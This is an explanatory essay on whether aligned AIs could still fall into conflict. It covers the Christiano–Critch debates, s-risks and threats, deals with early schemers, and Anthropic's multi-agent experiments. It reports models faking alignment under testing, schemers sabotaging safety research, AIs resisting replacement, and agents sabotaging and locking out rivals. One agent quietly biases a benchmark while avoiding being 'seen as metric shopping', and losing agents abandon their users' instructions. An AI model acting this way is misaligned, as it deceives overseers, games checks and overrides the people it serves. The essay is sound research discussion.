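Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped popularise the term "intent alignment", has pressed this objection in long written exchanges with Andrew Critch. They began after Critch argued in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) that contributions to alignment generally do little to protect humanity from extinction. Critch thought researchers could do more good by studying how multiple people and multiple AIs can live together safely.

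If the restaurant assistants were better negotiators than any human lawyer, A's assistant would see that both users were heading for 1. A would rather have 3, so a loyal assistant would tell her about the problem, contact B's assistant and draft an agreement. If no court would enforce it, the assistant could suggest that the users ask the town to introduce a fine. People have built courts, stock exchanges and arms treaties without such help, so they should do better with it.

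Christiano agrees that an aligned AI would not automatically succeed at bargaining. But he expects reasonably aligned AIs to face coordination problems very similar to those people face. He therefore thinks helping existing people and institutions coordinate is generally more valuable than studying how artificial agents learn to cooperate in simulations.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, added that people could hand the problem to an aligned AI. Even if that AI were bad at cooperating, it could design one that was good at it. It would also have a reason to become better at cooperating if it thought others might do the same. She found this plausible but still wanted more research on it.

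Research on cooperation can still be useful when every AI is aligned, because an AI may want to use a technique for avoiding conflict and not know how, or discover it only after a war has begun. This weakens the first step of one objection to cooperative AI. The objection is that an aligned AI will already use any technique that serves its principals' considered wishes, and no principal will install one that goes against those wishes, so researchers gain nothing by working on such techniques separately.

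If the objection is right, the only serious conflicts left would be those that people want, such as a war launched by a government that prefers conquest to any settlement. Those conflicts are a matter for politics, and a better-designed AI could prevent them only by disobeying its principal.

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, argued that reasonably effective alignment would remove most of the risk of the largest disasters. By his 2021 figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion a year, and China more than $14 trillion. If their AI advisers were honest, he reasoned, these governments would learn in time that unregulated competition was about to kill everyone, including their own leaders. They would be few enough to reach an agreement and powerful enough to impose it on companies and smaller countries.

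His argument is strongest when a few parties face a danger that would clearly ruin them all. But Critch worries about dangers that many parties create together, too gradually for any of them to give a warning.

### A race that no single company can leave

Critch set out this worry in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), using stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine is the cause.

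One of them describes what he calls the *production web*. Companies automate their management step by step. The most automated ones close deals fastest, so they trade more and more with one another, until together they can make almost anything without outside help. By the time people realise that these companies no longer serve them, people depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies keep producing and gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines do not.

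Critch uses the term *robust agent-agnostic process* for a process that continues in much the same way whichever agents carry out its parts. His most obvious examples are wars and economies. If one company refuses to cut corners, a competitor that does cut them takes its customers, so persuading any single company to behave better achieves little.

Christiano asked why an aligned AI running one of these companies would go along with this. The AI could explain to the board where things were heading and help negotiate a way out.

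Critch replied that the boards would have stopped holding such meetings. At first, each AI chief executive regularly checks its plans with its board. These meetings slow the company down, so a company that drops them gains on its rivals, and the others soon follow. An AI may warn its board that without the meetings it will make more decisions the board dislikes, but the board tells it to go ahead. The boards face the same dilemma as the restaurant users, and each wishes the others would stop skipping meetings. They could all gain from an agreement, but competition law may prevent one.

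Christiano considers such an AI badly misaligned. If it keeps a board happy from day to day while taking the company further from what the board really wants, it is doing what alignment researchers are trying to prevent.

Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. In the sense used here, intent alignment requires only that an AI try to do what its principal wants. An AI that gives an honest warning and then carries out the order it receives meets that standard. Christiano expects an aligned AI to protect what the board would want if it understood the whole situation. Alignment in this stronger sense would prevent more of the disasters Critch describes, but would be harder to achieve.

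Critch prefers to treat alignment as a matter of degree. If an AI acts as its principal would wish in 99.99% of its decisions, and its lapses are independent, it has only about a 37% chance of making 10,000 decisions without a lapse. Most lapses would be minor, and people could correct them, but only if someone was still checking.

They also disagree about how much it costs to look after people while competing. Christiano imagines an economy in which owners on average reinvest 99% of their income, while one owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest on living well. He estimates that this owner's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. The simplest growth model gives an even smaller loss, a little under a third, and wars and taxes routinely move far more wealth than that.

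Critch thinks that ignoring human values brings a much larger advantage early on, while companies and countries are racing to adopt AI. If two companies started at the same size, and one grew by 20% a year without human checks while the other grew by 10% with them, the first would be about 2.4 times as large after ten years. Governments might not react to the difference in any single year. Nobody knows how large the real advantage would be, and it may vary greatly between industries. Removing human checks might save a share-trading firm vital seconds, but a builder would still have to wait for concrete to set.

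A weaker part of Critch's story is his suggestion that AIs might find it easier to agree on simple aims, such as higher production, than on complex ones, such as protecting what people value. The parts of the economy devoted to production would then cooperate with one another better than the societies they came from do. Christiano asked how, for example, American and Chinese makers of the same product would come to cooperate more closely than their governments. A company that gave its best methods to a foreign rival would lose business, so competition should eliminate such sharing. Critch answered that two monopolies might charge each other lower prices if both gained. That is possible, but it falls well short of explaining how a whole economy could escape human control.

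### A stricter test

Clifton and colleagues asked the narrower question of when technical work on conflict between AGIs would achieve something that other AI research would not. Their first condition is that AGIs would not always avoid costly conflict without help. The second is that intent alignment is either insufficient or unnecessary for preventing such conflict. Alignment would be unnecessary if researchers could make even a misaligned AI less inclined to fight.

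The question here is whether alignment is enough to prevent *unendorsed conflict*, which results from AI decisions that none of the principals would approve on reflection. If a president orders her AI to start a war of conquest and would still endorse the order on reflection, the war is excluded because the fault lies with her and not with the AI.

By this standard, even the restaurant example is a doubtful case. On reflection, each user would approve of her own assistant's decision to defect, since she would otherwise have got 0, but neither would approve of the two decisions together. Clifton and colleagues admit that their definition is vague, and it does not clearly settle such cases. The example proves that loyal AIs can waste what their principals want, but designing the AIs differently may not be necessary, because a town council with the power to fine people could solve the problem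 instead.

A clearer case would be an AI entering a conflict that its principal would have forbidden. The same researchers' *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022) explains that an aligned AI would do this only if it lacked a skill it needed to avoid the conflict or misunderstood its principal's wishes, and consulting the principal failed to correct the mistake.

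An aligned AI has strong reason to ask its principal before it does anything irreversible. Suppose it would otherwise blunder into conflict in 10% of disputes, and asking prevents 80% of these blunders. Conflict would then follow in only 2% of disputes. Anyone who thinks aligned AIs will fight needs to explain why asking would not be enough.

One reason cooperation is still a separate problem is that the principal may not know how she wants her AI to bargain. She may know how much she would hate to lose a city, but she may never have considered whether her AI should commit to a demand before it knows what the other side will demand, or how it should respond if the other side has a different idea of fairness. Few people have settled views on these questions.

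### Choices that come too early

People may also fix the important choices long before the dispute begins. Suppose a government builds its military AI as a sealed system that no outsider can inspect, a sensible precaution against spies. Years later, the government gets into a dispute like the earlier one in which only A knew how strong it was. Because the AI can't prove its strength, there is again a 30% risk of a fight that wastes 20 of the 100 at stake, for an average loss of 6.

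The AI may explain all this to its government, which may now wish it had chosen a system that could disclose information safely. But replacing the system takes a year, and the crisis will be over in a week. The mistake was in the system's design, so it is too late for the AI to fix it by being loyal and consulting its government.

A bad bargaining policy can have the same effect. A commenter on Critch's post described a version of the flash war in which the AIs on both sides are mostly aligned. They are excellent at many things but poor at predicting how a rival will respond to a threat. Each persuades its leaders, in good faith, that automatic retaliation is the safest policy. An incident then triggers both policies, and the fighting moves too fast for anyone to intervene.

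Shulman found it implausible that leaders would completely and irreversibly hand over such a decision to an AI that was so bad at it. A system powerful enough to rely on should also be able to forecast the danger. That is a good reply if an AI's abilities improve together, but they may not. An AI can practise programming on millions of problems with known answers, whereas nuclear crises are rare and differ from one another. Leaders who have watched it beat their best programmers and planners could easily assume that it understands deterrence equally well.

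### Principals who change their minds

Consultation can also fail because the principal's wishes have changed. In the original bargaining example, A and B both gain from any split that gives A between 50 and 70. Country A's president would at first accept 55. Every evening she asks her AI for the best arguments for her country's claims, and it provides them without saying anything false. A year later she refuses to take less than 72, which is more than B will give. When the AI consults her, as it should, she tells it to fight.

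The principal approves of the war when it starts. To cover cases like this, Clifton and colleagues ask what she would have endorsed on reflection at the time she deployed the AI. By that standard, the war may well be unendorsed, even though the AI never disobeyed or deceived her.

A better adviser might have warned her that her views were hardening. But people also change their minds for good reasons, such as new evidence about what a rival has done. To know when to warn her, the AI would have to distinguish sound arguments about justice and war from merely persuasive ones, and philosophers have argued for centuries about how to do that. An AI trained on users' approval would also have had little practice telling them what they did not want to hear.

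### Principals who can't answer

In a catastrophe, there may be nobody left to consult. British prime ministers have long prepared for this by writing letters to the commanders of the country's nuclear-armed submarines, who are to open them only if an attack has destroyed the government. Each prime minister has to write without knowing who the attacker will be or whether survivors elsewhere will be trying to arrange a ceasefire.

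An AI in the commander's place could have much more evidence of the prime minister's wishes, including years of conversations with her, but it could still be wrong. If it fired because it thought there was a 70% chance that she would have wanted to retaliate, it would be taking a 30% risk of killing millions of people against her wishes. A cautious AI might not fire unless it was nearly certain, but a country that relies on deterrence may not want its AI to be that cautious.

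In such a case the war has usually started already, so the AI's mistake would make it worse rather than cause it. But a cyberattack or solar storm could cut an AI off from leaders who were unharmed. Clifton and colleagues use such scenarios to show that alignment could be insufficient, and do not claim to know how likely the scenarios are.

### Could the work wait for better researchers?

If aligned AIs arrive, they could probably study conflict much faster than people can now, so today's researchers might do better to concentrate on alignment and leave research on conflict to the AIs. The Center on Long-Term Risk takes this argument seriously, and accepts that researchers should give low priority to questions that can wait.

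Some questions about cooperation cannot wait for AIs to help with the research, because people will have to answer them before they have that help or in the first weeks of having it. People can decide later how AIs should divide the minerals on distant asteroids, but they may have to decide very early whether an AI can make threats that it cannot withdraw, and who judges its performance when it bargains. If those judges know little about bargaining, the AI may learn bad habits from them, which it will then bring to its research on the subject.

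The center therefore proposes a manual for the people who oversee the first aligned AGIs. It would cover how to train the systems to avoid known failures of cooperation. It might also include advice to prevent certain kinds of reasoning, such as reasoning about distant superintelligences. According to the theory of commitment races, such reasoning could lead an AI to bind itself to a foolish policy because of a rival it has only imagined.

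### What if every AI served humanity?

A bolder answer is to stop building AIs that serve one principal against another. If every AI cared equally about everyone, the restaurant assistants would compare totals. Two cooperators produce 6 points, a cooperator and a defector produce 5, and two defectors produce 2. An assistant that wants the largest total therefore cooperates by booking one table, whatever the other does. More generally, agents with the same goal can't be in conflict, though they can still fail to coordinate.

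In principle, making every AI impartial would solve the problem more completely than aligning each AI with its own user. But a selfish user would still do better with an AI that served her alone, so most people would have to give up an advantage. Governments could require every company to build impartial AIs. They would then need to check that foreign companies and armies were doing the same, which brings back the problem of verifying promises, this time between governments.

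People also disagree about what is good for humanity. Suppose one AI aims to raise total income and another aims to help the poorest first. A proposed dam would make ten million people slightly richer but force ten thousand poor farmers off their land. The AIs would disagree about whether to build it, and each could gain by its own standard if it acted before the other could stop it. Hammond and colleagues list *pluralistic alignment*, the task of aligning AI with people whose values differ, among the ethical questions that systems of many agents raise. Developers could give every AI the same compromise between moral views, but people would first have to negotiate it.

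Agreeing on a few shared limits would be easier. AI companies already train their models to refuse some requests, even from paying customers. If all military AIs refused to attack power grids or hospitals, for example, some of the worst conflicts might never happen, even if their governments disagreed about everything else. An AI with such limits is not fully aligned with its principal, but many people would consider the tradeoff worthwhile.

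The moral limits would have to apply to both sides. In the bargaining example, suppose neither country can fight without its AI. If both AIs refuse to fight, nobody loses the 20 that a fight would waste. If only A's AI refuses, A cannot fight if bargaining fails, so B can demand almost the whole 100. Each government would therefore prefer that only its rival's AI had the limits. Moral limits also do little about dangers that build up through harmless-looking steps, such as a company holding fewer board meetings, which no widely shared moral rule forbids.

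Even AIs with excellent values would need more than those values to cooperate well. Jonker (2023), in *Automation, Alignment, and the Cooperative Interface*, distinguishes the alignment of machines with human values from what he calls *social alignment*, which concerns how machines affect cooperation between people. In one of his examples, whether drivers cross a road junction smoothly depends on their turn signals, the road layout, traffic law and local habits of courtesy, and on how well these fit together. Two well-meaning drivers can still collide if neither knows who should go first.

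Jonker is especially concerned about work, where many adults learn to get along with strangers, including people with different opinions and backgrounds. He conjectures that automation could weaken the social ties and norms this creates, even if each machine did exactly what people wanted, and he proposes this as a subject for research. If he is right, this would be a problem for those who want to leave the remaining conflicts to human politics, because people might become worse at politics just as they came to depend on it more.

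### How much risk would alignment leave?

Clifton and colleagues expect most disagreement about this research to be quantitative, since few people would deny that aligned AIs could in principle fight. The existing estimates are personal judgements. In his 2021 exchange with Shulman, Critch put the chance at 10% or more that humanity would die out this century through two or more cultures competing to give up control of their technology. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at no more than about 3%. Both estimates had been higher three years earlier, and he had lowered them partly because computer scientists had begun to discuss such dangers more openly. Shulman thought that the United States and China, even with aligned advisers, might well ruin the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but probably would not.

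Even a small remaining risk could justify separate work if few people were studying it. Critch argues that the largest technology companies already have strong commercial reasons to make AIs that do what they are told, and much weaker reasons to work out how rival companies and countries could jointly restrain themselves. Christiano replies that in Critch's own stories the companies try to align their AIs and fail, so they could evidently use more help with alignment.

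Suppose that misaligned AI poses a 10% risk of catastrophe and conflict between aligned AIs poses a 2% risk, and that a thousand researchers work on the first problem and fifty on the second. One more person would grow the first field by 0.1% and the second by 2%. If a newcomer's impact on a risk is proportional to this growth, they would do four times as much good by working on conflict, although the risk is five times smaller. But if research on conflict is less than a quarter as effective at reducing its risk as alignment research is, the newcomer would do more good working on alignment. Christiano doubts that most of the technical work Critch recommends would help much, while Critch thinks that new technical ideas could change how whole societies cooperate.

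## Does cooperation between AIs matter if alignment fails?

Suppose alignment fails and several powerful AI systems pursue goals that nobody gave them. If they kill everyone, it may seem pointless to care whether they then fight one another, since the fighting would waste resources that people no longer need.

But the failure might be less complete. People might survive among AIs that don't care about them, and a war between those AIs could destroy the farms and power stations that people depend on. Or one AI might be aligned while its rival is not. In the basic bargaining example, A expects 50 from a fight and gets 60 from a peaceful split. If A is the aligned AI, people gain the extra 10, even though B doesn't care about them.

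Some researchers have another reason, which is that a conflict between AIs could end in something worse than extinction.

### Threats and suffering on a vast scale

The Center on Long-Term Risk works on *risks of astronomical suffering*, or *s-risks*. It defines these as risks of suffering in cosmically significant amounts, meaning significant even compared with all the suffering we should expect in the future. A terrible war on Earth might not qualify, but a civilization that spread to other stars and ran trillions of suffering digital minds would, though nobody knows whether digital minds can suffer.

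Most goals give an AI no reason to make anyone suffer. An AI that wants computing power might kill people to get their electricity, but it would gain nothing from their pain. Threats can give an AI a reason to cause suffering, because they work by exploiting what the other side cares about.

Suppose one AI, A, cares about suffering and another, B, wants only computing power. B demands 20 of A's 100 units and threatens to create and torment a million minds if A refuses. Nobody suffers if A gives in or if B is bluffing. But B will torment the minds if it has committed to carrying out its threats and A has committed to never giving in to threats. The theory of commitment races suggests that each might have made its commitment before it knew the other's policy.

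A threat to cause suffering makes sense only if someone powerful cares about suffering, so there would be nobody to threaten if every AI were indifferent to it. The worst threats may therefore be most likely when alignment has partly succeeded and an AI with humane values has to deal with one that lacks them.

The center's researchers have proposed a defence called a *surrogate goal*. A adopts an extra aim, such as keeping a harmless button unpressed, and treats a threat to press it exactly as it would a threat to torment a million minds. B can then threaten to press the button and expect the same response. If A is bound to refuse and B is bound to carry out its threat, B presses the button and nobody suffers. The scheme relies on the two AIs being able to inspect each other's goals, since B will go back to the original threat if it suspects that A doesn't care about the button.

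### Shaping an AI before it learns to perform

A surrogate goal is of little use if an AI wants to cause harm for its own sake. But if developers have failed to give an AI the goal they intended, it isn't obvious how they could make it less spiteful.

Developers' best chance to make an AI less prone to conflict may come early in its training. At some point, a capable AI may realise that its trainers will alter it if it reveals its goals. From then on it behaves well whatever those goals are, and more training mostly makes it better at pretending. Before then, training is still shaping its goals. Developers may fail to instil a precise goal but still influence broad traits such as spite or a love of risk. If so, they could reduce conflict even if alignment fails.

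Suppose developers train two AIs and keep whichever scores higher. One of them can either raise its own score by 2 or lower the other's by 3. Sabotage improves its lead by more, so this selection rule favours AIs that sabotage. If the developers instead judged each AI only on its own score, an AI would gain nothing from sabotage. They can make this change without knowing what goals the AIs will end up with.

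A contest can favour reckless AIs in a similar way. Suppose ten cautious AIs always score 10, while ten reckless ones each have a one-in-four chance of scoring 20 and otherwise score 0. The reckless ones average only 5. But if the developers keep the top scorer from one round, there is a 94% chance it will be reckless.

Human evolution offers a partial precedent. An outside observer might have predicted that people would sometimes want to help or hurt one another, because our ancestors' survival depended so much on how they treated their neighbours, but could hardly have predicted a love of chess or chocolate. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists several ways in which a desire to harm others can be useful. It can deter people from breaking rules, show that someone is willing to accept losses to win a dispute, or give an individual or group an advantage over rivals. Related species can differ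 in what prompts them to harm others. In one experiment, chimpanzees took away a partner's food mostly when the partner had stolen from them. In another, capuchin monkeys did so when the partner had more food, regardless of how it got it.

Language models learn first from human writing rather than from contests like these. That writing still includes rivals, bullies and people seeking revenge, and trainers can reward or discourage similar behaviour in the models early on.

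### What is the evidence?

This argument requires that a trait can form without anyone intending it and then survive later training. There is some evidence that unintended traits form. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models choose between tasks and then do the ones they chose. The models picked shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, and avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, and the training objectives did not explain many of them. However, a preference for shorter tasks is very different from spite. And if developers didn't foresee these preferences, they may find it hard to choose better ones.

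Other work concerns the *personas*, or characters, that models adopt. According to PC Gamer's *Deliberately giving AI a dose of evil may make it less evil*, researchers in a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic found that personas can unexpectedly develop traits such as "evil". They suggested that deliberately giving a model such a trait during training might weaken the trait afterwards. In a related method, *inoculation prompting*, developers tell a model to misbehave during training so that it is less likely to learn to misbehave unasked.

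*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites experiments in which models concealed their goals and appeared aligned only when someone was testing them. This suggests that a model can prevent its trainers from changing a goal it already has. None of this work tracks whether a trait such as spite persists from early training into a powerful AI that hides what it wants, which is the case that matters here.

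Trying to remove spite could also backfire. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton consider removing it as a possible way to reduce harm when alignment fails, but also discuss how doing so might cause harm. For example, an AI that never retaliated would be an easy target for threats. A comment on their work adds that spite in people tends to accompany other dark traits, such as sadism. If the same is true of AIs, one change in training might reduce or increase several of these traits. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) also warned that many intuitive measures could make s-risks worse.

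### Could people bargain with a misaligned AI?

People may have to deal directly with misaligned AIs, and Salib and Goldstein argue that under current law the two sides would be in a prisoner's dilemma. A company owns its AI and may switch it off or retrain it at any time. If the AI shares 40% of the company's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the company has good reason to replace it. The AI can foresee this, so it has reason to resist. That gives the company, and perhaps the government, more reason to act quickly. Each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace to conflict.

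New punishments would hardly deter an AI that already expects its owner to shut it down. A sweeping peace treaty between humans and AIs wouldn't be credible either, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, the destroyed side couldn't enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose instead to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might then trade a cancer cure for computing time, and the prospect of more trades would give both sides a reason to keep the peace.

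Suppose an attack on people would be worth 40 to an AI on average, including the chance of failure. Without trade, peace is worth nothing to the AI because its owner will replace it. If trade brings it 5 a year, and it values each year nine-tenths as much as the year before, peace is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, so it does better by trading. But if the AI grows stronger and an attack becomes worth 60, the same trade no longer keeps it peaceful.

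People must also keep having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think they could, even if AIs were better at every job, because an AI might still gain by leaving some jobs to people and spending its own time on more valuable ones. People's work could therefore be worth buying, but an AI might still prefer to take the land and electricity that people use.

*Making deals with early schemers*, a 2025 proposal from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, suggests that developers make deals with misaligned AIs while those AIs are still weak. A *schemer* is an AI that hides its real goals and plays along while it waits for a chance to gain power. An early schemer has little chance of taking over, and its developer will soon replace it with a more capable AI that may not share its goals. Developers could offer to pay it to reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and help make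 its successors safe.

Suppose that without a deal, such an AI has a 0.5% chance of getting control of the future, and a later AI has a 50% chance. With the early AI's help, people could cut the later AI's chance to 30%. They promise the early AI 2% of all future resources if they stay in control. If it believes them, the deal gives it an expected 0.7 × 2% = 1.4% of the future, almost three times what it could expect alone. People's own expected share rises from about 50% to about 69%. But if the AI thinks there is only a one in four chance that people will keep the promise, the deal gives it an expected 0.35%, which is less than the 0.5% it could expect alone, so it refuses. To get its help, people would then have to promise it nearly 3%.

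### Why would either side believe the other?

The proposal applies Fearon's theory of war to such deals and finds that the main obstacle is a lack of believable promises. An AI has unusually good reasons to distrust people. Researchers routinely test models in invented situations, so an offer may be another test. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out how much control people have over what an AI sees and believes. An AI also can't own property or enforce a contract, and a later government could confiscate whatever it had received.

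One argument concludes that honest deals between developers and AIs are impossible. If a developer can make a fake contract look exactly like a real one, the fake gets the same help from the AI and costs less. A clever AI will realise this and reject sincere offers too. The argument assumes that convincing fakes are easy to make and that later AIs will never learn of the trick. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* replies that an AI able to do advanced AI research, as a dangerous one probably would be, should know fairly well how hard a given piece of evidence is to fake. It also favours payments an AI can check at once and nobody can take back.

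Companies could start building trust with AI systems before they need it. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) proposes that a company promise not to lie inside a reserved pair of tags, apart from a few stated exceptions, and stop users from typing those tags. The company would try to make sure its models knew about the policy, and would avoid making false offers of cooperation to any version that did not. It would also save the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of every model it had released, so that it could later compensate a model for harm it suffered by helping. The policy would restrict tests that deceive models, which are one of the main ways to discover whether models are dangerous. Forethought would still allow many such tests, but each exception gives a model another reason to doubt what it reads.

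People would also have doubts, because they can quickly check a security flaw that an AI reports, but not a promise never to seize power. An AI could also secretly do poor work on years of alignment research that nobody fully understood. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares this to training a hungry dog, which obeys for food only as long as the trainer can see what it is doing. Even a confession may be hard to use, because an AI may be unable to give compelling proof that it is misaligned, as a comment on *Making deals with early schemers* notes.

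It is also unclear who would be making the deal. A model may act like a different character in each conversation, and an agreement in one may not bind it in the others. Redwood Research suggests training the model on documents about the deal so that it has this information in every conversation.

Experiments so far give limited support for making deals with AI. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes one in which Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish let Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus object to tasks instead of pretending to go along with them, in some cases offering to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid the $4,000. But offering money had no more effect than offering the chance to raise its objection with Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic. The result shows that an offer can change what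 a model does, but gives little reason to think that payment would sway this model.

### Objections to paying

Rewarding AIs for confessing to scheming may encourage them to scheme. Transformer points out that if a company pays $5,000 for each proof of past scheming, a model could scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. An AI may also lose more than it gains by confessing honestly, because its developer could respond by retraining it or withdrawing it from use.

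The people negotiating with the AI may have no right to offer what it wants. No company can promise 2% of the future, and a government might strongly object to one that negotiated privately with a dangerous system. Small offers avoid this problem but may not tempt an ambitious AI, while large ones could help it take over. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* also considers AIs with abhorrent aims, such as ruling over digital minds as a sadistic dictator. People might reasonably prefer to risk a takeover by some later AI rather than give such a system any influence.

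There may also be very little time for deals. If AI advances fast enough, a developer might go within days from having a model it can control without paying to having one that no longer needs its money. Slower progress would leave more time, and a developer could prepare by not training its models to refuse every deal.

### When people benefit from AIs' distrust

Cooperation between misaligned AIs could be bad for people. Suppose two of them could take over a company together but not separately. If each expects the other to betray it afterwards, both may decide not to try. Being unable to make believable promises can cause wars in other situations, but here it protects people. A method that let the AIs make binding commitments to each other would remove that protection. The attack on Hugging Face has already shown that AI agents can act together against their developer's wishes.

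Deals with early schemers also depend on AIs having trouble bargaining with each other. An early AI can side with people or with the more powerful AIs that will come later. Redwood Research thinks people have a large advantage because they already exist and can negotiate openly, whereas a later AI can't promise anything yet. If AIs found a reliable way to bargain with their successors, people would lose much of that advantage.

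Making AIs less spiteful seems less likely to help them plot against people than giving them better ways to make promises, because plotters need trust more than goodwill. Less spiteful AIs would still find it slightly easier to plot together. But people can't count on rivalry between AIs to keep them safe either, since two AIs fighting over a power grid could harm the people who depend on it as much as two that had agreed to share it.

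### Extinction or suffering?

Someone who accepts all this might still prefer to work on preventing misalignment. An AI that is merely indifferent to people seems a much more likely failure than one that torments them, and alignment research addresses both. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that preventing only the worst conflicts should be easier than also achieving everything else people want from AI. It also thinks very few people are working on the problem, and if alignment fails early, there will be no aligned AIs to take over the work. But it concedes that influencing an AI after alignment has failed may be harder than making the failure less likely.

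The choice then depends heavily on how much worse than extinction one thinks astronomical suffering would be. Suppose there is a 20% chance of misalignment, which would lead to extinction 99% of the time and to astronomical suffering through conflict 1% of the time. One team could cut the chance of misalignment from 20% to 19%. Another could leave it at 20% but halve the 1%, with extinction happening instead in those cases. If extinction counts as a loss of 1 and astronomical suffering as a loss of *k*, both compared with a good future, the alignment team prevents an expected loss of 0.01(0.99 + 0.01*k*) and the conflict team prevents 0.001(*k* − 1). The conflict team does more good if *k* is above about 12.

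Someone who thinks a future full of suffering would be as bad as a good future would be good might set *k* at 2 and support the alignment team, while someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering would set it far higher and support the conflict team. The result also depends heavily on how much anyone can influence a misaligned AI. If the conflict team could cut the 1% by only a tenth instead of a half, *k* would have to be above 101 to favor that team.

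## What do today's AI agents do when their aims clash?

Fearon's theory explains why capable agents might fight, but it doesn't estimate how often they will. Companies now sell agents that work unsupervised for hours, so researchers can give several of them incompatible instructions and record what happens. Some groups of agents nearly always make peace, while others sabotage one another for hours or use nuclear weapons in a simulated war. The same model can be among the most cooperative in one experiment and among the most aggressive in another.

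### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the experiment closest to an ordinary workplace dispute. The researchers started three copies of one of the company's Claude models and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language (in one run, Rust, TypeScript and Go). The program ran on a computer that all three could access, and none knew at first that the others existed. Each run lasted up to four hours, and the researchers ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

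So an agent that had just installed its Rust version might find a few minutes later that a TypeScript version had replaced it. Every model that Anthropic tested quickly assumed that somebody was obstructing it on purpose, where a person might have suspected a mistake or a colleague with different orders. The agents began to sabotage one another. They shut down rival programs, wrote software to keep shutting them down automatically, and blocked one another's accounts. To protect their own work, some disguised it as a rival's.

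Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by outcome. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all three agreed to stop or settled the matter another way. The remaining runs were never settled. Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or stayed unsettled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models ended within two hours.

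The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look gentler than it was, because in some of the runs that ended in a truce, one agent first locked the others out and only later restored their access and made peace.

A lockout can be better for the users than a continued fight. Only one language could replace the old one, so at least two of the three users were bound to be disappointed. If one agent wins in ten minutes, one user still gets what she asked for, whereas nobody does if all three keep fighting until the program is unusable. That second outcome is a pointless conflict in the sense used here. An agent running on Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model, considered locking the other two out. It noted that this might harm real colleagues, and weighed that against an endless fight that would leave the program useless to everyone.

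In Fearon's theory, each side knows that it has an opponent and what the dispute is about. These agents had to work out both, and at first they assumed the others were hostile. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents recognized that the others were following different instructions. They wrote messages explaining the problem, apologized for the sabotage, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly". Anthropic thinks Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they repeatedly failed to consider what the others were trying to achieve. A notice that other agents were working on the program might have prevented much of the fighting, though it would not have settled which language to use.

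### Settling the matter with a contest

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to settle that question themselves. They tested which language performed best, and the winner would keep the program. In one of these runs, Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents handed the program over.

The agents that lost abandoned their users' instructions because they had agreed beforehand to accept the result and treated that agreement as binding. This is much like drawing lots for a prize that two sides can't divide.

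The Rust agent was still trying to win. It looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust, and in its private reasoning it warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". People who negotiate the rules of a competition often do the same. A slightly biased contest may still be better for everyone than hours of sabotage.

It is less clear that the users would have approved. Suppose the TypeScript user had chosen that language because it was the only one her staff could maintain. A performance test doesn't measure this, so her agent would have given up something she needed in a contest she didn't know about. A well-aligned agent would have asked her first. Anthropic sees a general tension between people wanting agents to resolve problems alone and wanting them to stop and ask when their instructions are in doubt.

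### Copies that all defect at once

Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to one another. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards. Anthropic describes this in a single sentence and doesn't give the payoffs, the models used or the number of runs, so it is little more than an anecdote. Still, it raises a problem for the argument that copies of a model will cooperate because they reason alike, since these agents all made the same choice and still defected.

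With the payoffs from the restaurant example, two agents that cooperated for ten rounds would get 30 each. If each instead planned to cooperate for five rounds and then defect before the other did, each would hope for 5 in the sixth round but get 1 in that round and in each of the four after it, for a total of 20. An agent that expected its copy to have the same plan would see that the plan gained it nothing.

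Similar agents can also overwhelm something they share. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to submit computing jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. This was the same problem as with the restaurant bookings. Agents acting as sellers in a simulated market did restrain themselves, but by agreeing to keep prices high.

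### Two leaders in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied a far more dangerous kind of dispute by having language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, though newer models have since appeared. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all.

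On each turn, both sides moved at once. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and announced what it intended to do. It then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack, with diplomacy and conventional war in between. Occasionally an accident turned a model's choice into a more extreme one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

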